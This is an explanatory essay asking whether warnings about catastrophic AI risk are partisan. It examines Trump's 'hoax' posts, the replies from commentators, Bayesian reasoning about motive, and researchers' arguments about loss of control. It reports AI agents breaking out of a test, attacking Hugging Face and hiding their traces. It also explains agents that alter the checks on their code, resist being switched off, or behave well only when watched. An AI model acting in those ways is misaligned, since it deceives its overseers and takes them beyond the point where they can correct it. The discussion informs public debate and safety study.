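# Are Warnings About Catastrophic AI Risk Partisan?

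## What would it mean for a warning about AI to be partisan?

In September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity is a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that he also accused Democrats of promoting the fear. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which develop advanced AI, had been calling for more government oversight because they thought AI outside human control could be destructive. Whether such warnings are partisan depends on what "partisan" means, and the charge conflates several meanings.

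### What the warnings are about

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specifies that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Some official definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A single model that a company can't reliably control in its own data centre could meet the EU definition but fall far short of the 2026 report's.

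Suppose a company gives a security test to a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The agents find a way to score better outside the test environment, break out, and hide the traces. Something very similar happened in the summer of 2026. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents, working towards a test objective that people had set, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store code, and tried to cover their tracks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. It would have been loss of control in the strict sense if, for example, the agents had also copied themselves onto rented computers in a dozen countries, faster than anyone could find the copies and switch them off.

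The 2026 edition of the safety report lists three conditions for such an outcome. The systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do so. None of this requires malice or consciousness. A bad propensity can arise by accident during training. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intended.

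Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of society. This could happen through loss of control or through misuse, such as a person using an obedient system to help make a biological weapon. Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. So someone who finds extinction far-fetched has not yet answered a warning about loss of control, though public argument often treats the two as one claim.

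Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded an advocacy nonprofit, describes it as vastly superhuman and therefore very difficult, if not impossible, to control, according to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. A US executive order of 29 September 2026 gave the phrase a second, official meaning. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and, for now, gives the new term the old term's legal definition, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026). A politician who promises to encourage super intelligence may therefore mean only AI in general, rather than the future system that researchers mean when they warn against superintelligence.

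### Four claims in one word

The word "hoax" suggests, first, a partisan motive. On this reading, the researchers, executives and public figures who publicly warn that AI could cause a catastrophe do so to help a party. Private messages showing that they timed warnings to a campaign would be strong evidence for this. So would their silence about equally worrying systems while their own side held the White House. Warnings would count against it if they predated the quarrel, if people repeated them under presidents of both parties, or if making them lost people money or standing.

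A party may use a warning for reasons that differ from those of the person who gave it. Democratic strategists see a political opportunity in AI. According to the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), the Democratic group Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million in the 2026 midterm elections on behalf of candidates who wanted more regulation, and in November it announced research, starting at $1.1 million, into how to talk with voters about AI. This is good evidence of what the strategists want, but very little evidence of what a computer scientist wanted when writing a paper on runaway AI.

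Calling a warning "partisan" can also mean that the people giving it belong to one side. Relevant evidence includes party registration, campaign donations, past government jobs and stated political views. The warners should be compared with AI experts who do not share the worry, rather than with the country as a whole. If most of the warners were Democrats, but the other experts leaned Democratic to the same degree, party would not explain why some warn and others don't. Even if the warners did belong to one party more often, that would not show that they were speaking for it.

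A third claim is that ordinary people believe or reject the warnings according to their party, whatever the warners' own politics. Opinion polls can test this by measuring the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer. A large gap that persists across differently worded questions would support the claim, and a small or unstable one would undermine it. But a gap can have more than one cause. It may come from a party cue, which is a signal from a party's leaders about what its supporters should think, or from older differences in how much people trust scientists, companies or government. To separate these causes, researchers need polls from before and after a leader spoke, or experiments that show the cue to only some respondents.

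The remaining claim is that the two sides disagree mainly about regulation, and not much about the danger itself. *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall, argues that a vast regulatory regime would do little more than enable regulatory capture, the bending of rules to favour the companies they should restrain, and shift liability onto taxpayers. The article also calls the warnings fearmongering, so it disputes the danger as well as the remedy. The claim gains support if people who oppose new rules rate the danger about as high as people who favour them, or if they become more receptive to the warning when it comes with a remedy they like. It loses support if the parties split on questions about the danger alone. It would also fail, at least for voters, if those of both parties agreed on the rules. The Associated Press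 reported that David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference in November 2026 that AI is a rare issue where voters of both parties embrace regulation.

Any of the four claims can be true while the others are false. If every researcher in a laboratory votes Democratic but the laboratory publishes the same findings whoever is president, the membership claim is true and the motive claim is false. If a Republican president then denounces the findings and Republican voters stop believing them, the audience claim also becomes true, even though the researchers have done nothing differently.

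### What a motive does to a warning

Even if the motive claim were true of a particular person, it would not follow that the person's warning was false. An opposition politician who hopes to embarrass the mayor may be right about cracks in a bridge. Logicians call "you only say that because of your party" an *ad hominem*, an attack on the person who makes an argument, and count it as a fallacy when the personal fact has no bearing on the argument.

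Sometimes, though, the personal fact is relevant. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* describes a defence lawyer who points out that a witness cheated on taxes. The lawyer commits no fallacy, because the court has to decide whether to take the witness's word, whereas an argument can be judged without trusting the person who makes it.

Most people have to take warnings about AI as testimony, because they cannot examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) and could not interpret the results if they did. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. Goldman thinks the novice may use evidence of the experts' interests and biases, among other things. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's credibility suffers badly. An interest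 can also bias an opinion that someone sincerely holds. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

A short formula shows how much a warning should move a listener:

odds after = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

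Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. P stands for probability, and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies the theorem to arguments from more and less reliable sources. When the ratio is one, the warning was equally likely whether or not the danger was real, so hearing it should not change how likely we think the danger is.

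Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives some danger a 10% chance of being real. The reader thinks a certain scientist would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the scientist's warning moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. Now suppose the scientist has a political motive that raises the chance of a false warning from 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio drops to about 1.3, and the same warning raises the reader's estimate only to about 13%.

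So the motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but the estimate still goes up slightly. For a warning to lower it, the scientist would have to be *more* likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and ordinary partisanship does not have that effect. The objection that "they are only saying it for political reasons" is a reason to move back towards one's starting estimate, but not to go below it or to conclude that the danger is imaginary.

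The reader usually has to guess at the motive. When a source's reliability is uncertain, Hahn and colleagues average over the possibilities. If the reader in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that the scientist is politically motivated, the chance of a warning when there is no danger becomes 0.4, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6, and the estimate rises to about 18%. An accusation of bad motive should therefore count only to the extent that evidence supports it, though in practice it may count for more. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which accusations of conflicts of interest were particularly effective at lowering the credibility of scientific findings.

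Interests can also make a warning more credible. Someone who would suffer for speaking up is unlikely to do it without good reason. If the chance of a warning is 0.4 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it is not (invented figures again), the ratio is 8, and a warning raises the estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 47%. Trump came close to this point when he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, though he meant it as a criticism of their business sense. Their call for regulation makes the warning more credible if the regulation would ruin them, but less credible if it would shut out their competitors. Interests also matter when judging reassurances. Jensen Huang, who has described the risks as overblown, runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and demand for chips could fall if AI development slowed.

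The membership claim has some force against a long list of signatures, because the signers may not have formed their views independently. If a second scientist, as reliable as the first one in the example, studies the question separately and also warns, the two ratios multiply to 16 and the estimate rises to 64%. If the second scientist merely repeats whatever the first one believes, the estimate stays at 31%. Goldman shows that even without complete copying, the second opinion adds nothing if its holder is just as likely to go along with the first scientist when the first is wrong as when the first is right. On this account, a hundred warners from one social and political circle might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones, unless there is reason to think that they reached their views separately.

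Arguments and experiments depend much less on anyone's motive, because other people can check them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of its authors separately rated each study on whether its test measured the intended trait, whether it covered the whole trait, and whether the result would carry over to the real world. The paper's overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The studies covered systems released up to mid-2025, which newer systems have since surpassed. Three of the paper's six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the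 dangers of advanced AI, so a sceptic may want to give the verdict less weight. The sceptic can still check it by rating the same 19 studies on the same questions.

Few members of the public will do that. For them, someone else's check is more testimony, though it carries extra weight when the checker had every reason to hope for the opposite result. Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence may be an expert's track record. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see who was right. A prediction of human extinction offers no such chance to learn from the result, but narrower warnings do. ABC News reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of his worry that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that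 ends in September 2027.

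## Who has called the warnings a political scare tactic, and on what grounds?

The charge began as a complaint about one company, Anthropic. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", or chief AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark and that he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Neither remark mentioned a political party. The reasoning behind such a charge is that rules passed by frightened legislators shield big companies from competition, because big companies can pay for lawyers and safety audits that new ones may not be able to afford.

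*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has also described alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. ("Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster.) That claim does involve politics, but it is about a lobby, which could have wanted the same things in a year without an election.

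In September 2026, critics began linking the warnings to the midterm elections. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that spread widely. That week, Basu reports, Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. On 12 September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slowdown. The next day a New York Post column, Miranda Devine's *Obama and the Dems are suspiciously sounding the 'AI apocalypse' alarm* (2026), compared the "scare campaign" to the "climate hoax" and called it convenient that matters had come to a head just as the midterm season opened. Trump's allies had therefore made most of the argument before he spoke of a hoax.

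### Trump's posts of 14 September

In his first post that Monday, Trump questioned why business leaders would ask for ruinous regulation. He also called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments, as Stan (2026) notes in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying the AI scare was "no different from" those affairs and the other "HOAXES and SCAMS that America was forced to endure". His supporters associate these names with a familiar story in which his opponents invent a scandal to bring him down.

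Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that Trump then published three more posts within 20 minutes of one another. In one, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*, he wrote that those who say AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood "are the same people" who said climate change would extinguish the world. He called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that the public would soon learn whom they were working for. In the next post he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the idea of an AI takeover was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". In the last, he listed more supposed hoaxes and made the partisan charge: "These are all Radical Left Dumocrats, who never give up, but seldom win". He added that he hoped the voters had "seen the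 light".

indy100 quotes, without a date, a further post in which Trump wrote of an "AI Hoax being perpetrated by the Radical Left Dumocrats" and likened it to their warnings of death from extreme heat. "What happened?" he asked.

Trump also mentioned China, writing that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* took this to mean that China was behind the conspiracy, though his words imply only that China gains from it. The Chinese government's own statements were mixed. The newspaper reports that on the same Monday, China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on the country, while a foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering" in the American debate.

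These posts contain no evidence of coordination. Trump named Amodei but described no payment, meeting or message connecting Amodei or Coxon to a Democratic campaign. He relied on what he saw as a resemblance between the AI warnings and earlier episodes that he regards as frauds.

The next day, reporters asked Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, what the president had meant. Johnson said that everyone had "seen this movie before". He described a pattern in which somebody creates a catastrophe, the media and social media get "spun up", and people hear that they will all be dead in ten years. Johnson said Trump meant that this prediction is false, and Truthout quotes Johnson as saying, "That's a hoax".

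Johnson's claim is much narrower than Trump's. Johnson denied that everyone *will* die, which is compatible with a one in ten chance that everyone will. His claim is also compatible with Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, since Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and did not predict that everyone would die. The hoax, as Johnson describes it, is the claim that everyone is certain to die, which few careful warnings include.

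### How commentators took it up

On the evening of 14 September, the broadcaster Larry Kudlow made the charge in *The AI armageddon, like the climate hoax, is an election-year Democratic ruse* (2026). The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* collects remarks by other hosts who made similar comparisons that day and the next. The article comes from Media Matters, a group that exists to criticise conservative media, so its selection of remarks is hostile, though it quotes the hosts directly.

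Sean Hannity, a Fox host, accused Barack Obama of urging Democrats to spread fear about AI as they had about global warming. Ben Shapiro of the Daily Wire called the warnings "pretty redolent of the climate change apocalyptic talk", with its vanishing ice caps and drowning polar bears. Laura Ingraham said they reminded her of the first months of "COVID hysteria". Jesse Watters predicted that "some people get rich and we all still survive". Will Cain made the more substantial point that fear, promoted by vested interests, had set nuclear power back by half a century. If he is right, a false alarm about a technology can do lasting damage.

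Two Townhall columns make the case at greater length but differ about who is to blame. The historian Victor Davis Hanson, writing about six weeks before the midterms, argues that "the Left apparently needs a new existential crisis to blame on Trump". Josh Hammer calls the alarm a "moral panic" and "a form of digital COVID-19", but he does not blame it on Democrats. He says both parties are unpopular and looking for a scapegoat, and he complains that figures from across the political spectrum have joined in.

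Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported on 23 September that many Republicans in Congress dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab by AI companies. This was close to Sacks's original accusation.

### "The very same people"

Trump repeated the climate comparison on 22 September before the United Nations General Assembly. He said that the "very same people" who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years were now saying that AI would kill everyone and robots would attack. *AI safety warnings are not confined to one group of people* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, reports that he also said this group had come up with the Russia hoax, the Ukraine hoax, climate change and open borders. PolitiFact rated the claim "False" the same day.

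PolitiFact did find that effective altruism, a loose movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, works on both climate change and AI safety. But politicians of both parties have voiced or acted on the fear that AI threatens humanity's existence, and some people on the left have dismissed that fear as "alarmism". The loudest recent warnings have come from the AI industry's leaders.

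Both dismissal of the AI warnings and support for them cross party lines. The left-wing site Wonkette worries about a "rapidly warming climate", but its *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) agrees with Trump about AI, ridiculing the warnings as problems that technology executives "made up in their own heads" to lift share prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, who boasted that AI safety had united Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Cumming has a professional interest in making the cause look broad, but Hammer, whose interest is closer to the opposite, also reports that Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same anti-AI event in Washington.

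A defender of Trump might answer that he was speaking loosely about a political camp, which can have a few defectors. That is a fair reading of a speech, but it makes his claim a weaker reason to doubt the warnings, because a person's failed predictions count against that person's next one and only weakly against those of someone who votes the same way.

### The grounds for suspicion

Take away the insults and several separate arguments remain. An accuser can be right about one of them and wrong about the rest.

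The simplest argument is about timing. The Patriot Post's *What's Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026) calls the timing "deeply suspicious", and Hanson writes that Democrats seized on the alarm "almost on cue" after Coxon's resignation. There is evidence that Democrats saw a political use for the issue. The Los Angeles Times reports that on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, Obama said at a fundraiser that AI should move to the centre of the party's agenda, in Congress and on the campaign trail before the 2028 primaries. Hanson also quotes John Kennedy, a Republican senator who has proposed AI regulation, saying that Democrats "clearly are trying to politicize this". Kennedy could be right without anyone having invented the danger, and the evidence that Democrats used the issue doesn't settle whether the timing explains the warnings themselves.

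In his better argument, Hanson suggests that people who believed their own warnings would behave differently. He points out that Anthropic had just built a biology laboratory run entirely by AI, although AI-made plagues are a common example in warnings of AI catastrophe, and that OpenAI was resisting legal liability for harm its products cause. In June the administration had barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos and Fable 5, two models whose cybersecurity risks the company had publicised. AI companies and AI-risk campaigners objected to the ban.

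These examples do put pressure on the companies' sincerity, and the liability one seems to me the hardest to explain away.

The ban on foreign users is weaker evidence, because someone can believe a model is dangerous and still think nationality is a poor test of who should use it. All three examples also concern companies, so they do not discredit a university researcher who sells no models.

A third ground is shared funding. RedState's *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists* (2026) repeats the commentator Kevin Bass's claim that a "tightly financially entangled regulatory capture cartel" was behind the Coxon story. Bass wrote that investors in Anthropic were paying almost everyone involved, and he named Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. The general claim that one pool of money supports much of the field has a factual basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in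 April 2026 that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this produced a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. If so, the warners' opinions are less independent than a long list of names suggests. But shared funding does not show that anyone arranged Coxon's resignation. It is also weak evidence of a plot to win the midterms, since most of the money was spent before those elections were near.

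The critics' last ground is that the proposed remedy is nearly always more government, and they suspect that its supporters wanted that before they began warning of the danger. Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Hanson lists international agreements that he considers failures, from the League of Nations to the Paris climate accord. Kudlow warns that the left, led by Sanders, wants to stop the industry completely. RedState objects to Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would suspend AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It also repeats an investor's claim that developers could face 20 years in prison under the act.

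Sacks developed this argument furthest. In a September statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he told the companies that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but that they should "stop pretending" to need anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel, and of wanting a regulatory approval process that would override product liability. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Official approval could then serve as a defence in court.

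The companies can reply that a firm that slows down alone gives the lead to a rival without reducing the danger. Sacks's suspicion about liability still deserves an answer, and readers could test it by reading the rules the companies propose.

Sacks and RedState's account is hard to combine with Trump's. Trump's question assumed that regulation would ruin the companies, whereas Sacks and RedState think executives seek it because it would protect them, and the same rule cannot do both. It is also not obvious why Democrats spreading the scare to win votes would need help from executives spreading it to gain market share. Both groups could be exploiting the same fear for their own reasons, but then the scare would not be one hoax with one author.

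### What the accusers concede

Few of the accusers say that AI is harmless. Trump told the United Nations that AI is "not fake, it's actually amazing, but we have to be careful", as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Even in his posts of 14 September, he boasted that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things and already held "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He objected there to new controls, arguing that the existing ones and a strong president were enough.

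On 13 September, two days before he explained the word "hoax", Johnson said that AI executives should sit down with Congress and work out safety rules, according to TMZ's *Speaker Mike Johnson Calls for A.I. Safety Laws* (2026). He ruled out a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, but said the task was to balance national security against "making sure the models are safe". Hammer accepts that some regulations are "desirable, even necessary". Hanson calls the AI rules that Kennedy and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have proposed reasonable. RedState's half-joking headline presents a few killer robots as an acceptable consequence of keeping leftists from controlling information, which is a disagreement about priorities more than about likelihood.

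Hammer concedes the danger of chatbots that tell a troubled girl how to harm herself or help a man rob a bank, and Sacks has cyberattacks in mind. These are cases of misuse or bad advice, and most are far from catastrophic. A person may want rules against all of them and still think loss of control is a fantasy, so these concessions don't mean that everyone secretly agrees. Still, "hoax" poorly describes the position of the accusers themselves, who accept some danger but reject the largest one and dislike the proposed remedy.

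Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained that neither Trump nor the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had said anything useful. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that Guterres had turned the subject into a science-fiction film by warning of killer robots, while Trump had made it a "nonissue". Hoffmann thought the interesting debate was over which mechanisms provide control.

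### Do past false alarms count against this one?

Nearly all the accusers compare the warnings to those about climate change and COVID-19. Hanson makes the comparison most fully. His list of panics starts with *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 bestseller in which the Stanford professor Paul Ehrlich predicted that population growth would bring global catastrophe. The list then includes environmentalism, the nuclear fears of the 1980s, the #MeToo movement, COVID-19 and the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd.

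Ehrlich's forecast is a good example for Hanson because a credentialed expert predicted a catastrophe, many educated people believed it, and famines on the predicted scale did not arrive. Most of the other entries fit less well. #MeToo and the Floyd protests were not forecasts. Carl Sagan's "nuclear winter" was a prediction of what would happen if the superpowers fought a nuclear war, and they did not fight one, so nobody found out whether he was right. On COVID-19, Hanson himself writes that the virus "warranted serious concern" and that more than a million Americans would die of it. He objects to the school closures, lockdowns and vaccine mandates. That makes the pandemic a real danger with a disputed response, so a "digital COVID-19" would be grave.

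The climate example is the least accurate of all. Trump's line about death in 12 years refers to a 2018 UN report, which warned that the world was 12 years from a long-term breach of 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. The report said that extreme weather would become more dangerous and that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over 82 years, but it did not say that everyone would die. Studies now put the breach within the next few years, so the forecast looks roughly correct. The planet has warmed by 0.45°C in the past 12 years, according to US government figures cited by the Associated Press, although Trump told the assembly that it had been cooling.

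Trump also said that "nobody was dead". In response, Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* cites an estimate by the Lancet Countdown, a research collaboration, that heat killed 546,000 people a year over the past decade. Some of those deaths would have happened without global warming. But the same researchers found that 84% of recent heatwave days would not have occurred without climate change, so it is very hard to believe that climate change killed nobody.

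Sceptics can point to one real revision. In 2026 climate scientists dropped their worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as implausible, and Trump celebrated this as an admission that the projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" AP's *Trump distorts recent revisions of scientific projections of global warming* (2026) explains that the scenario, which projected about 4.5°C of warming between the mid-1800s and the end of this century, was one of several and never the most likely. Nine of the ten climate scientists AP interviewed said it had been unlikely but plausible when it first came out. It became implausible partly because wind and solar power spread so fast. A warning can look like a false alarm afterwards because people acted on it, so a list of disasters that never happened will include some that people prevented.

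Suppose, though, that Hanson's list were better: ten confident warnings of catastrophe, all from different people, and ten failures. How much should that lower anyone's estimate of the next one? A simple starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. If *k* out of *n* past cases came true, the rule gives the next case a probability of

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, after ten failures and no successes, and about 1% after a hundred failures. It assumes that the cases are alike and that nothing else is known about them, and someone who began as a firm sceptic would end up with a lower estimate. A long record of failure therefore justifies starting with a low estimate, but not zero, and even a 1% chance of everyone dying would be alarming.

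The record is also weaker evidence than it seems that the earlier warners were foolish. If each of the ten had honestly and correctly put the risk at 10%, and the risks were independent, the chance that none of the disasters would happen would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the warnings were empty, that chance would be 100%. The clean record is therefore a little under three times as likely if the warnings were empty, which is modest evidence against them. Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch climate scientist who led the revision of the scenarios, made a practical version of this point to AP, saying that as someone living in a country that could flood, he would not want his government to look only at its best guess.

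Every past warning of human extinction has failed to come true, but if one had, nobody would be here to record it. Our survival therefore doesn't show whether the past risks were small or large. The same reasoning doesn't apply to warnings of smaller disasters, which would have left survivors to record them.

Johnson's remark about having seen the movie before suggests a better argument than the one about the "same people". Alarm spreads whoever gave the first warning and whether or not it was true, because newspapers gain readers from frightening stories, campaigners gain donors, and politicians gain an issue. If there would have been just as much alarm without a real danger, the amount of alarm should not persuade anyone. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ignore how many headlines AI received in September 2026. Cain's nuclear example adds a reason to be careful with the remedy,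 since a mistaken ban can do a lot of harm for decades.

But the argument applies to the alarm, not to the events that prompted it. A reader might accept everything Hanson says about earlier panics and start with an estimate of 8%, or odds of 1 to 11. The reader then learns that AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers. If that was four times as likely in a world where loss of control is a real danger as in one where it isn't (an invented figure), the odds become 4 to 11 and the estimate rises to about 27%. A sceptic may well think four is too high, but would have to defend a lower number by discussing the agents and what they did, rather than Paul Ehrlich's mistakes in 1968.

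## What have the researchers who warned said about loss of control?

Before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed, Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, expected machines to escape human control. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a safeguard, but thought the human species would still feel greatly humbled.

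Much of today's urgency comes from an idea published in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

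The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most of the letter concerns the benefits of AI, and it doesn't predict a catastrophe. The signers asked for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want them to do.

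By 2023 the warnings were much blunter. In May that year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So did Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI and later won him a Nobel Prize.

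The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further than the one-sentence 2023 statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, but the company heads who had signed in 2023 did not. That isn't surprising, since the 2023 statement committed nobody to anything and a prohibition would have stopped a project on which their companies were spending billions. The 2023 statement is good evidence that many people took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed on what to do about it.

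### How people could lose control

Most of the researchers who warned share an argument that begins with how companies build AI agents. Developers train a model to predict text, then give it tasks and score the results. After each round, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This produces a system that works persistently towards an outcome, which is what customers want. Developers don't write its goal into the code, and they mostly have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to aim for.

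An AI system may have learned the wrong goal. Suppose a company rewards a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of checks. The agent can earn the reward by writing good code or by altering the checks. If cheating succeeds even a few times during training, the agent may come to aim at passing the checks rather than at writing good code, and nobody will notice until someone inspects the work. Russell often compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including when he touched his food.

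Language models, though, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may understand what people mean much better than the god who granted Midas's wish. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised this possibility at a public event in March 2026 with Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic of the researchers who have warned about AI. Kestin's point weakens the old worry that a machine will take instructions too literally. It does less to answer the case of the agent that alters the checks, because that agent may know exactly what the company wanted and alter them anyway.

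The researchers also argue that a system with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction. Imagine an agent whose task is to keep a website online for a year. It estimates a 95% chance of success if it keeps running and a 40% chance if somebody switches it off next week. An agent that chooses whatever makes success likelier will prefer to stay on, even if it has no fear of death or love of power. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The agent would also have reason to make backup copies and acquire money and extra computers, because these help with almost any task. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same means, a tendency philosophers call instrumental convergence.

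The strength of this argument depends on the task. A program that translates one page gains nothing from a second data centre. The worry grows as companies give agents longer and more open-ended work, and as success at that work comes to depend on resources the agent could acquire for itself. Developers can train an agent to accept being switched off, but they cannot be sure the training would hold because, as noted earlier, they cannot be sure what a system has learned.

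Bad goals are hard to spot and correct because overseers mostly see how a system behaves in tests, and they can penalise only the misbehaviour they catch. A system can avoid the penalty by behaving well, or by misbehaving only where nobody is looking. If it can tell a test from real use, good test results are weak evidence of what it will do later. Some of its work may also be too fast or too complicated for people to follow. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight at Anthropic, wrote that nobody can yet align such systems dependably and that existing methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

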